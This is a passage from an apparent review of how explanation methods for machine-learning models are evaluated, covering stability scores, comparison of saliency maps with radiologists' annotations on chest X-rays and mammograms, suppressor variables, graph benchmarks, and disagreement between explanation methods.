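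None of these divisions changes the score of a constant explanation, which is zero because the explanation never changes. A relative score penalises explanations that change more than the model does, but not those that change less. The local faithfulness condition of Sengupta and colleagues adds the missing minimum change, but a usable version would have to accept the gradient of a linear model, which is constant.

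### Neighbours that cannot exist

Random noise can also distort the score by creating impossible applicants. Suppose that x₁ in the two-input model is an applicant's total debt and x₂ is the mortgage, both in units of £100,000. The mortgage is part of the total, so x₂ is never larger than x₁, and the correct explanation for every real applicant is (1, 0). For someone with a total of 1.00 and a mortgage of 0.99, random changes of up to 0.1 make the mortgage larger than the total about 45% of the time. The max-sensitivity is then 1.41 and the Lipschitz estimate about 200, as before, even though the explanation never changes among real applicants.

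Unrealistic changes can also hide instability. Suppose a decision tree first splits on a yes/no column, stored as 1 or 0, at 0.5. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 will practically never move a value across the split, so every neighbour gets the same explanation. A real applicant who gave the other answer would go down a different branch and could get a different explanation.

Models can also behave strangely where they had no training data. Laugel and colleagues trained a classifier on two measurements of iris flowers, deliberately choosing a setting that would cause this problem. The classifier created small regions that it assigned to a class although they contained no training examples. Of the counterfactual explanations they generated for it, 17.8% had no continuous path to a real example of the same class that stayed within the class. If a neighbour used to test stability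 falls in such a region, the explanation can change sharply, and the score then reflects an accident of training that may never affect real flowers.

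## Comparing explanations with expert annotations

A coherence test compares an explanation with a reference from outside the model, whereas stability tests compare explanations only with one another. For images, the reference is usually a region an expert has outlined, and the tester measures how well the saliency map matches it. For text, the reference is the words that annotators have marked. Much of the image work is medical, especially on chest X-rays, for which radiologists have outlined diseased areas in several public datasets.

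### From a heatmap to a score

The annotation is a set of pixels, while a saliency map gives every pixel a number. The tester therefore chooses a threshold and keeps only the pixels that score above it, which turns the map into a region too. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the two regions share by the area they cover together:

IoU = |M ∩ A| / |M ∪ A|

Here M is the thresholded map and A is the annotation. Identical regions score 1, and regions that do not overlap score 0.

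Suppose the annotation covers 100 pixels and the map covers 300, of which 90 are inside the annotation. Together the regions cover 310 pixels, so the IoU is 90/310 = 0.29, even though the map includes 90% of the diseased area. A 40-pixel map wholly inside the annotation scores 40/100 = 0.40, although it misses 60% of the area. Both maps could come from one heatmap at different thresholds:

| Threshold | Pixels in the map | Pixels inside the annotation | Share of the annotation found | IoU |
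|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 90 | 90% | 0.29 |
| Medium | 120 | 75 | 75% | 0.52 |
| High | 40 | 40 | 40% | 0.40 |

A map's size limits its score. A map three times as large as the annotation cannot score above 0.33, however well placed it is, and a map 0.4 times as large cannot score above 0.40. The 300-pixel map scores close to the maximum for its size, so its low score is mostly due to the threshold. Some studies instead report the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. On a single image, Dice always ranks maps in the same order as IoU but gives higher numbers, here 0.45, 0.68 and 0.57.

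The hit rate, also called the pointing game, needs no threshold. The tester finds the highest point of the heatmap, counts a hit if it falls inside the annotation, and reports the share of cases with a hit. The heatmap in the table scores a hit because its 40 highest pixels are all inside the annotation. It would still score a hit if the rest of the map covered the whole chest. Chance hits are also more likely when the annotation is large, since a random point falls inside an annotation covering 20% of the image one time in five.

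### The CheXlocalize study

A 2022 study introduced CheXlocalize, a widely used set of chest X-rays with expert outlines. The study's networks were trained on CheXpert, which has 224,316 chest X-rays labeled with the findings in each image but not their locations. The test set had 668 X-rays from 500 other patients and covered ten findings, including an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid around the lung (pleural effusion), air around the lung (pneumothorax), lung lesions, and support devices such as pacemakers and tubes.

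Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined every finding as the ground truth. Three others, with 9, 10 and 18 years of experience, outlined the same findings under the same instructions as a human benchmark. These three also marked the most representative point of each finding so the researchers could compute a human hit rate.

The researchers tested seven explanation methods. They ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4 networks, and also ran DeepLIFT, Eigen-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion on DenseNet121. Eigen-CAM shows the dominant pattern in a layer's activations, regardless of the predicted class. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, and occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how the output changes. The researchers set the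 thresholds with Otsu's method, which looks for the value that best separates high-valued pixels from low-valued ones. Using thresholds tuned on separate images did not significantly change the comparison with the radiologists.

Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally located the findings best, but on average its IoU was 24.0% below the benchmark radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% below. The largest gap in IoU was 76.2%, for lung lesions. Grad-CAM had a significantly lower IoU than the radiologists on five of the ten findings and a significantly lower hit rate on seven. Its IoU was significantly higher on two, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), and on consolidation it was more than twice theirs. Its hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs for any finding.

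Accurate classification did not guarantee a well-placed heatmap. The networks recognised support devices with an AUROC of 0.969 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), yet the heatmap's highest point fell on the device only 35.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the radiologists. As in the husky example, the researchers could not tell whether the misplaced heatmaps came from the networks or from Grad-CAM.

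Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. The researchers rescaled size from 0 for the smallest example of each finding to 1 for the largest, then fitted a straight line to IoU against size. The predicted IoU was 0.566 higher for the largest examples than for the smallest. They suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse heatmap is the cause. It has only 14 × 14 cells, stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is about 143 pixels across. If a lesion is 70 pixels across and the heatmap highlights only the cell containing it, the IoU is still only about 0.24.

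A radiologist's annotation and a heatmap can also differ in shape when both are reasonable. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedicalPatchNet* that a radiologist marking cardiomegaly often outlines the whole heart, while a heatmap typically highlights only the edges that help the network most.

### Radiologists as the ceiling

An IoU of 1 is an unrealistic target because radiologists outline the same finding differently. The benchmark group's highest average IoU with the ground truth was 0.720, for cardiomegaly. Its hit rate was above 0.9 for four findings but only 0.51 for consolidation. A heatmap that beats the benchmark on consolidation agrees with the two ground-truth radiologists more closely than the three benchmark radiologists did, but it may not locate disease better than a radiologist does.

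Differences in drawing habits also affect this ceiling. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, compared the two groups' outlines on 1,294 pairs of image and finding. The median area of the benchmark group's region was 68% of the ground truth's, and the benchmark group's region was larger in only 15% of pairs. A region 68% as large as the reference cannot score above 0.68, even if it lies entirely inside the reference.

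Using the looser outlines as ground truth probably helped Grad-CAM. The choice of reference group doesn't affect the IoU between two groups of radiologists, but it does affect a heatmap's IoU. The CheXlocalize researchers noticed that heatmap regions tended to be much larger than the experts' outlines. Tighter outlines would probably have lowered the heatmaps' scores and widened the 24.0% gap.

### Where radiologists look

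Explanations can also be compared with an expert's eye movements, which record where the expert looked rather than what the expert chose to outline. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) used 91 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each read in front of an eye tracker. For each reading, they made a heatmap by placing a blurred spot wherever the eyes had paused, with longer pauses counting for more. They compared these heatmaps with Grad-CAM and with attention maps, which are weights inside a network that control how much each location contributes.

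The ceiling was the similarity between one radiologist's gaze and the average gaze of the other four. Their pixel-by-pixel correlation was 0.632. But an outline of the lung area, drawn by a program that did not look for disease, scored 0.637. Radiologists look mostly at the lungs and the centre of the chest, so any map that covers this area correlates well with their gaze.

To remove this advantage, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues subtracted from each map's score its correlation with the average gaze over all the X-rays. The radiologists' score fell to 0.028 and the lung outline's to −0.187, while the best version of Grad-CAM scored 0.029. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as closely as other radiologists' gaze does.

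That conclusion is too strong. Before the subtraction, this version of Grad-CAM correlated only 0.343 with the radiologists' gaze, so its correlation with the average gaze must have been about 0.31. For another radiologist's gaze, the figures are 0.632 and about 0.60. The differences are equal, but another radiologist's gaze matched much better overall. A ceiling of 0.028 is also barely above 0, the expected score of a random map. On a second corrected measure, where random maps score 0.5, the radiologists still scored higher, 0.558 to 0.529.

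Radiologists also look at places where they find nothing wrong, so their gaze is a questionable standard for judging an explanation of a single diagnosis. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues found that Grad-CAM matched gaze best when they averaged its heatmaps for all 14 labels with equal weight, including labels for findings the patient did not have.

### How much position and threshold contribute

The lung outline's high score suggests that a heatmap may earn some of its score just by covering the area where a finding usually appears. Qiu tested this for overlap scores. Qiu converted each heatmap to a rectangular box and counted it as correct if its overlap with the expert's box reached 0.1, a fairly lenient threshold. The controls were boxes of the same size that were shifted from the predicted position, placed at random or centred in the image. A method passed for a finding only if it reliably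 beat the best of these three controls.

On ChestX-ray14, a public collection with 984 boxes drawn by radiologists, the test was uninformative for cardiomegaly because enlarged hearts are always in about the same place. A fixed box was right every time under one of the overlap measures. On the other seven findings, Grad-CAM and its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), beat the moved boxes on only two to four. On CheXlocalize, they beat the moved boxes on two or three findings out of eight to ten. The benchmark radiologists passed the test on four to seven findings out of seven or eight, so it is difficult but can be passed.

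The radiologists' result varied so much partly because of the drawing habits described above. Radiologists passed on seven of eight findings by IoU when the tighter outlines were the prediction and the generous ones were the reference, but on four when the roles were reversed. A small box usually stops overlapping the target when it moves, while a large one often still touches it.

Qiu also measured the effect of the threshold. When the threshold was half of the heatmap's range, a common choice, CAM's boxes on ChestX-ray14 had a median area 5.9 times that of the expert's box. They reached an IoU of 0.1 in 52.7% of cases and an IoU of 0.5 in 14.1%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduced the median area to 2.1 times that of the expert's box. The share of boxes that reached an IoU of 0.1 rose to 58.8%, while the share that reached 0.5 halved to 7.1%. The best threshold therefore depends on how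 strict the test is. ChestX-ray14 has no separate annotated images for choosing the threshold, so a researcher who tunes it there has to use the same images for the final score.

The rule for turning a heatmap into a box can matter even more. Qiu's own method, PACE, multiplies the CAM heatmap by a map of how unusual each patch looks compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. The usual rule draws the box around the largest connected region above the threshold. With this rule, PACE reached an IoU of 0.1 in 63.6% of cases and Grad-CAM in 56.9%. When Qiu drew the box around the region containing the heatmap's highest point, PACE fell to 42.0% and Grad-CAM hardly changed, at 56.1%. PACE's heatmaps consist of several separate regions, and the rule determines which one the box is drawn around.

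### Scoring only the correct predictions

The CheXlocalize study scored heatmaps only on images where the finding was present, and calculated IoU only where the method had also produced a region. The researchers did not want to penalise an explanation for the classifier's mistakes, and they had told the benchmark radiologists which findings to outline. But a doctor using such a system would also see heatmaps for its false alarms.

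Including or excluding the mistakes can reverse a ranking, as happened with MedicalPatchNet. MedicalPatchNet cuts an X-ray into 64 square patches, runs the same network on each patch separately, and averages the 64 scores into its prediction. The patch scores form the heatmap, so the model needs no separate explanation method. Wienholt and colleagues also made a scaled version of the heatmap, which multiplies every patch score by the predicted probability for the whole image. They compared both versions with heatmaps for an ordinary network, EfficientNetV2-S, which classified the ten CheXlocalize findings about equally well (an AUROC of 0.908, against 0.907 for MedicalPatchNet).

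| Heatmap | Mean IoU, true positives only | Mean IoU, with false positives and false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| MedicalPatchNet, scaled | 0.168 | 0.069 |
| MedicalPatchNet, raw | 0.164 | 0.056 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.052 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.215 | 0.049 |

Here a false positive is a heatmap region for a finding that the patient does not have, and a false negative is a finding with no region. Both have an IoU of 0, so the right-hand column depends heavily on how often they occur. Dividing the right-hand column by the middle one suggests that about 41% of the counted cases were true positives for the scaled MedicalPatchNet and about 23% for Grad-CAM++. These shares are rough because the table averages over ten findings, but they suggest that MedicalPatchNet leads in the right-hand column because it makes fewer of these errors, rather than because its regions fit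 better. Scaling helps with this, since a low predicted probability lowers the values of the whole heatmap and can push them below the threshold.

Wienholt and colleagues prefer the wider average because doctors most need reliable visual feedback when the model is wrong. However, a false positive gets the lowest possible score, 0, whatever the heatmap highlights, even if a doctor could see from it why the diagnosis is unreliable. In one example, the networks wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, and all the heatmaps highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition.

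In a test of *LENS*, a 2026 model for mammograms (breast X-rays), the explanation's highest point fell inside the radiologist's box for 86.5% of the 140 images with correct predictions and 36.5% of the 53 with incorrect ones. The overall rate was 73.1%, so excluding the incorrect predictions would have raised it by about 13 percentage points.

The link between confidence and location was milder in the CheXlocalize study. The more confident the network was, the higher the heatmap's IoU, for all ten findings. Part of this link follows from the procedure, because the researchers blanked out any heatmap whose predicted probability was too low, which gave it an IoU of 0. The hit rate involved no such step, and it was linked to confidence for only four findings.

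### Newer models on CheXlocalize

Language models that accept images can be asked directly where a finding is. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) laid an 8 × 8 grid over each CheXlocalize X-ray, told the model which finding was present, and asked for the grid cell where it was most prominent. An answer counted as a hit if the radiologists' outline covered at least half of the cell. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and MedGemma, a smaller medical model from Google, on nine findings, leaving out support devices.

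The table compares their results with those of Wienholt and colleagues and the 2022 study. So that every row covers the same nine findings, some of the averages combine the published figures for each one.

| Source of the location | Hit rate, nine findings | Hit rate with support devices |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark radiologists | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 (2022) | 59.9% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% | Not tested |
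| MedicalPatchNet, scaled | 47.8% | 47.1% |
| MedicalPatchNet, raw | 46.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4 | 39.1% | Not tested |
| Grad-CAM on EfficientNetV2-S (2026) | 38.7% | 37.6% |
| MedGemma | 17.7% | Not tested |
| Random grid cell | 11.9% | Not tested |

Wienholt and colleagues conclude that MedicalPatchNet locates disease better than Grad-CAM, but this holds only for Grad-CAM on their own comparison network. The 2022 version of Grad-CAM, which averaged the heatmaps of several DenseNet121 networks, has a hit rate about ten points higher than MedicalPatchNet's. The two Grad-CAM hit rates differ by about 20 points, so a hit rate measures the network and explanation method together, as Elangovan and Ting argued about stability.

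GPT-4 (92.3%) and GPT-5 (89.6%) beat the 2022 Grad-CAM (81.8%) on one finding, an enlarged cardiomediastinum. The cardiomediastinum, the heart and the tissue between the lungs, is always in the middle of the chest. GPT-4 also chose central cells for oedema (fluid in the lungs) and often pointed at the heart. MedGemma, with its randomness turned off, chose one of the same two cells in 96.7% of its answers, whatever the finding.

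A radiologist classified the models' misses on frontal X-rays. Anatomically implausible locations, such as a shoulder for a pneumothorax, made up 6.3% of GPT-5's answers, compared with 18.0% for GPT-4 and 29.9% for MedGemma. Most of GPT-5's misses were therefore near the outline or in a plausible part of the chest. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised MedGemma's hit rate to 32.0% but helped the other two models little. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

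An answer about location is also a weaker kind of explanation than a feature attribution, since the model was told the diagnosis. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tests the reasons for an answer more directly. Among models that used the image, covering a radiologist's box changed only 17.0% to 28.1% of answers. This may be partly because the test covered only one box, even on X-rays that had several.

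Older vision-language models match an image against a phrase such as the name of a disease, and a heatmap can show which areas match best. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of these models on seven chest X-ray datasets. The best model, CARZero, had a hit rate of 83.7% on a pneumonia dataset but 5.6% on a pneumothorax dataset and 33.4% on CheXlocalize. The paper's main IoU figures use the best of about 100 thresholds, so they are closer to an upper limit than to what a user would get. Hit rates rose closely with classification accuracy (R² = 0.92). In the 2022 study, by contrast, one network classified support devices well but located them badly.

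### Mammography

Researchers in other specialties often skip the comparison with experts. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026) searched five databases for work published from 2015 to January 2026 and included 14 studies. Five offered only explanations that looked plausible. That 36% share is close to the 33% that Nauta and colleagues found for explanation methods in general from 2014 to 2020. Seven studies measured the quality of the explanations on their own data, and two also checked explanations across datasets or hospitals. None tested whether explanations helped radiologists. The review left out conference papers, where much machine-learning research appears, so it may miss some of the more technical evaluations.

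A benchmark by Cerekci and co-authors compared heatmaps with boxes that radiologists had drawn around lesions. The hit rate was 0.41 for Grad-CAM, 0.35 for Eigen-CAM and 0.30 for Grad-CAM++. Counting only true positives raised these figures by at most 0.01, unlike in the LENS test. This may be because LENS uses the suspicious regions it selects to make its prediction, so a poor selection can cause a wrong prediction, whereas Grad-CAM runs after the prediction and cannot affect it.

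Boxes suit some lesions better than others. LENS's highest point fell inside the box for 87.5% of images with suspicious calcifications (small bright specks), but for only 42.9% of the 14 images with architectural distortion, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape without a clear lump. Pesapane and colleagues note that a box may not capture such a diffuse sign, so a low score may reflect the annotation as much as the heatmap.

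A lesion box is the wrong reference for some models. Several of the 14 studies concern models that predict a woman's risk of developing cancer in the coming years, often from mammograms with no visible lesion. In one of them, Klanecek and co-authors found that explanations concentrated on a lesion-like area when the cancer was up to about a year away, but reflected general features of the breast, such as tissue density, when it was more than three years away. Pesapane and colleagues recommend that researchers state what an explanation should represent before choosing a test. For long-range risk, they suggest checking stability over time or agreement with known breast characteristics.

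## Checking coherence without expert annotations

Expert outlines cost radiologists' time, and most datasets have none. Researchers can still test explanations if they find another reference. They can generate the data themselves, so that they know which features determine the label, or apply the explanation method to a model simple enough to read. They can also turn general knowledge of the subject into checks, or compare the explanation with those of other methods. Nauta and colleagues sort these tests under the Co-12 properties as follows:

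| Substitute | Reference for the explanation | Papers in the catalogue | Properties it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | The rule that generated the labels | 18 | Faithfulness, completeness and coherence |
| Transparent model | The model's own weights or rules | 7 | Faithfulness and completeness |
| Domain knowledge | What specialists expect | About 60, including comparisons with annotations | Mainly coherence |
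| Agreement between methods | Explanations from other methods | 10 | Coherence |

A test on synthetic data can measure either faithfulness or coherence, depending on whether the model has learned the rule that generated the data.

### Synthetic data and the suppressor problem

A researcher can write a rule, generate examples from it, train a model on them, and check whether the explanations point to the features in the rule. Nauta and colleagues describe a set of artificial flower pictures by Oramas and co-authors, in which colour separates the classes. A good heatmap should cover the coloured area. The test assumes that the model has learned the intended rule, so Nauta and colleagues recommend reporting the model's accuracy, which should be almost perfect.

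But a model can be perfectly accurate and still use a feature that says nothing about the label. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, explain how. Suppose y is +1 for patients with a disease and −1 for healthy people, and the two groups are the same size. A blood test gives x₁ = y + d, where d is a disturbance that differs from person to person and has nothing to do with the disease. A second test measures only the disturbance, so x₂ = d. The model f = x₁ − x₂ then recovers y exactly:

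x₁ − x₂ = (y + d) − d = y

If d follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a model that uses only x₁ is right for 84% of people, and one that uses only x₂ is right for half. The model f, which uses both, is right every time. A feature like x₂, which improves predictions although it is unrelated to the outcome, is called a suppressor variable. A suppressor variable can get the largest weight. For example, if the disturbance were ten times as strong in the first test as in the second, the best model would give x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of −10.

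Suppressors are plausible in real data. Wilming and colleagues imagine a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A model given a patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

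There are therefore two correct lists of important features. Only x₁ is related to the disease, but the model uses both x₁ and x₂. An explanation that left out x₂ would agree with the data and misdescribe the model. For a patient with y = 1 and d = −0.5, so that x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, four methods give these scores:

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP or integrated gradients, starting from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
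| SHAP with conditional averages | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

The conditional version of SHAP replaces a missing feature with values typical given the known ones. If only x₁ = 0.5 is known, the model's average output is 0.46, and if only x₂ is known, it is 0. x₂ therefore adds nothing when it comes first and 0.54 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.27. The activation pattern is the covariance of each feature with the model's output, and it is zero for x₂ because the disturbance is unrelated to y.

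Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list methods that give suppressors non-zero scores, including gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations. They propose that a feature should get a non-zero score only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. They consider this necessary for the usual purposes of explanations, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or finding new causes of a disease. But the requirement is wrong for someone who only wants to know what the model computes, because f depends on x₂.

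Faithfulness tests that alter features confirm this dependence. Shuffling the x₂ values between patients lowers the accuracy of f from 100% to 76%. Haufe and colleagues consider such results a flaw in these tests, because the tests give higher scores to methods that highlight a suppressor. However, the result describes the model correctly.

Wilming and colleagues tested the problem on synthetic images of 8 × 8 pixels. They placed a class-dependent signal in the upper left and lower left corners and a distractor that did not depend on the class in the upper left and upper right, then added noise to every pixel. A classifier can remove the distractor from the upper left corner by subtracting the upper right pixels, which makes those pixels suppressors. The team generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly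 accurate when the signal was strongest.

They then used AUROC to measure how well each method's scores separated the signal pixels from the rest. LIME and two methods based on shuffling feature values levelled off at around 0.6, close to the chance level of 0.5. SHAP did moderately well, while the activation pattern and two related methods for neural networks came close to 1 with the strongest signal. Some methods, including the shuffling methods, gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which contained no signal, than to the lower left, which contained only signal and noise.

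LIME can score low here even if it describes the classifier accurately, because the reference listed only the pixels related to the class, and a faithful explanation had to include others. A method can also score high without explaining the classifier faithfully. In these images, the covariance between each pixel and the class label, which can be computed without a model, is enough to find the right pixels. Wilming and colleagues noticed that the best methods' heatmaps for single images hardly resembled those images, and suggest that statistics of the whole training set dominate these maps.

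The test therefore measures whether an explanation agrees with a known fact about the data, which is a form of coherence. It measures faithfulness only if there is separate evidence that the model uses the features in the rule and no others.

### Wrong references for graph models

The same problem affects graph neural networks, which make predictions about networks of linked points, such as the bonded atoms of a molecule. A typical benchmark attaches a small pattern, or motif, to a larger random graph, makes the label depend on the motif, and treats the motif as the ground-truth explanation. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber et al., 2021) describes ways this comparison can fail, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several of them.

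In one case, the network has to distinguish graphs with motif A from graphs with motif B. It can learn to look only for B and to answer "A" by default, using a bias term, a constant that the network adds regardless of the input. No part of a graph with motif A then supports the answer "A". An explanation method that does not highlight motif A gets a low score, even though the network never used that motif.

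The network may also need only part of the motif. A common motif is a "house" of five linked points, and *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that smaller pieces of it can lead to the same prediction. A faithful method that highlights only the necessary piece gets a lower score for leaving out the rest of the house.

Some benchmarks are also too easy. If the motif always sits next to the point whose label the network predicts, a method that highlights the nearest neighbours will find it without using the network. According to *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), even a random choice of points or links can recover the reference explanation in some benchmarks. A tester can detect this by scoring such trivial explanations alongside the real ones.

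Finally, a network may have learned its task badly, or its architecture may force it to use parts of the graph outside the motif. Faber and co-authors designed three benchmarks to avoid these problems. In one, called infection, a point's label is its distance from the nearest infected point, so the explanation is the path between the two. This ties the reference explanation closely to the label, but the tester still has to check that the network uses the path.

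### Models that can be read directly

Researchers can test faithfulness on a transparent model, such as a small decision tree or a linear formula, so they don't have to guess what the model has learned. They run the explanation method as if the model were a black box, then compare the method's scores with the model's actual weights or rules.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested LIME without expert annotations when they introduced it. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, and limited the models so that each prediction depended on at most ten words. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words that the models used.

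This result shows that LIME can find the right words in a simple model. It is weaker evidence about complex models, because the test relies on a method working as well on a deep network as on the transparent model. Logistic regression is an especially easy case for LIME because LIME fits a linear formula to the model's behaviour. A decision tree is harder, since its output changes in steps.

The tester also has to work out the correct score for each method. The weights of x₁ − x₂ are 1 and −1, and the gradient reproduces them. SHAP measures how far each feature moved the prediction from the average, so its correct value for a linear model is the weight multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. For x₂ in the example patient, that is −1 × (−0.5 − 0) = 0.5. SHAP correctly gives this patient 0.5 for both features, but a tester who compared signs with the weights would mark the second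 score as wrong.

Some tests use a less certain reference. Nauta and colleagues mention one that replaced the transparent model with a random forest and treated the forest's built-in importance scores as the truth. Those scores are themselves the output of an explanation method, so the comparison is closer to testing whether two explanation methods agree.

The classifiers in the 8 × 8 experiment were linear, so Wilming and colleagues could also read their weights. The weights marked the suppressor pixels in the upper right corner, and a linear model's gradient equals its weights. The gradient therefore gets a perfect score as an explanation of the model but a lower score against the data rule on the same images.

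Haufe and colleagues conclude that even a linear model cannot be interpreted without knowledge of the data. Suppose that in a second dataset x₁ and x₂ are unrelated to each other and the outcome is y = x₁ − x₂. The best model is again f = x₁ − x₂, but high values of x₂ now go with low values of y, whereas x₂ was unrelated to the outcome in the first dataset. A method that looks only at the model cannot tell the two datasets apart, so it cannot always be right about whether x₂ is related to the outcome.

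This limits what an expert can learn from a transparent model, but the model is still just as good a test of faithfulness. A faithful explanation only has to match what the model does with its inputs, which the weights show exactly.

### Known risk factors and expert ratings

Researchers working with real data often know something general about the subject even when nobody has annotated the individual cases. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, compared earlier taxonomies and found one that calls coherence "faithfulness", which makes it easy to mistake a coherence score for evidence about the model.

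A simple check is whether the explanations give features the expected signs. A bank can list the features whose effect it knows, such as debt, which should lower the chance of repayment, and count how often the signs match. Another check is whether the explanations rank features in the expected order, for example the credit score above the salary. Both checks assume that the model has learned the usual relationships and that the explanation's scores have the meaning the tester gives them.

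That second assumption often fails. With SHAP, an applicant whose debt is below average should get a positive score for debt, because a small debt raises the prediction above the average. A check that expects a negative score for everyone would reject a correct explanation. Instead, the tester can check whether the SHAP score for debt falls as debt rises across many applicants. Gradients, like the local Lipschitz estimate, depend on units, so switching salary from thousands of pounds to pounds can move it from first to last in the ranking. The features need a common scale for the ranking to be meaningful.

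Suppressors can also reverse the expected sign. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may use age to calculate how far a patient's pressure is above normal. Suppose normal pressure is 120 at age 40 and 135 at age 70. A 40-year-old and a 70-year-old who both have a pressure of 150 are 30 and 15 above normal, so the model gives the older patient the lower risk. An explanation will then show that age reduced the predicted risk. A doctor who knows that age does not protect against the disease might reject a sound model.

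Data scientists use sign and rank checks in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods at American technology and financial companies. Nineteen said that the direction of a feature's effect was critical information, and 16 looked at the relative order of particular features. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal. The first counted bankruptcy towards the refusal and the second counted it against, and the data scientist said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not the second.

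Both explanations described the same prediction by the same model, so choosing the one with the expected sign could not make the prediction more trustworthy. The unexpected sign may have been the faithful one, as with the earlier score of +0.25 for debt.

Chemistry allows a more precise check. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) uses real molecules and tasks for which the reason behind each label is known, so researchers can compare an explanation with the part of the molecule that justifies the label. The paper reports limitations in existing explanation methods for graph networks. Real molecules avoid the objection that the inputs are artificial, but a network may still reach the right label using some other part of the molecule.

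Researchers can also ask experts to rate explanations directly. The Co-12 catalogue lists 27 papers in which people rated explanations for qualities such as reasonableness, usefulness or trust. Only two papers tested whether people had learned enough from explanations to predict the correct answer for new cases on their own.

Ratings are easy to collect but combine several judgements. A radiologist who gives a heatmap two out of five may dislike the model's reasoning, the way the method described it, or the blurry colours. Haufe and colleagues add that experts may reject a correct explanation because the model uses a real pattern that nobody has discovered yet, or accept an incorrect one because it sounds familiar. Expert ratings therefore test only coherence, as the sign and rank checks do.

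### Agreement between explanation methods

When no outside reference is available, researchers can compare explanation methods with each other. Nauta and colleagues describe this as an alternative way to test coherence, in which methods the field already accepts replace expert knowledge. The test depends on those methods being reliable and making different errors, so that they are unlikely to agree on a wrong explanation.

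Krishna and colleagues made the first thorough study of how often methods disagree. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one said that the sizes of the scores were not comparable between methods, so Krishna and colleagues defined six measures that ignore size. Suppose one method scores debt −0.25, income −0.08 and years in the job +0.05, and another scores debt −0.20, income −0.06 and years in the job +0.09. The measures give these results for the three features:

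| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features that both methods have in their top three | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Features in the same position in both rankings | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top features with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features with the same position and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two rankings | 0.5 |
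| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.67 |

Feature agreement is always 1 here because the applicant has only three features, and all of them are in the top group. The measure becomes informative when there are many more features than the top group includes.

A 2022 study compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and eight models and found that they often disagreed. It also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The study made disagreement between explanations a research topic of its own.

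Researchers can also train a model so that explanations of it agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanations to the training objective, with an adjustable weight. When two methods agree on such a model, it is partly because the training rewarded agreement, so their agreement is weaker evidence that either is right.

*EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues, 2026) measures coherence as agreement between explanation methods. It tests nine models on each of three kinds of time series: vibrations of computer-controlled cutting machines, heartbeats and welding currents. The models classify either the raw measurements or a compressed version made of discrete codes, each standing for a short stretch of the signal. For every model, the study compares the scores of up to five explanation methods by cosine similarity.

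They also tested faithfulness by removing the stretches that each method scored highest and comparing the damage to the model's performance with the damage from random removal. Zero means that the method did no better than chance. The table shows two models for each source, the one with the best result on this removal test and the one with the highest agreement:

| Data | Model | Agreement between methods | Best removal result |
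|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting machines | VQ-VAE codes with a simple network | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Cutting machines | SAX codes with a simple network | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Heartbeats | Simple network on raw data | 0.71 | 0.21 |
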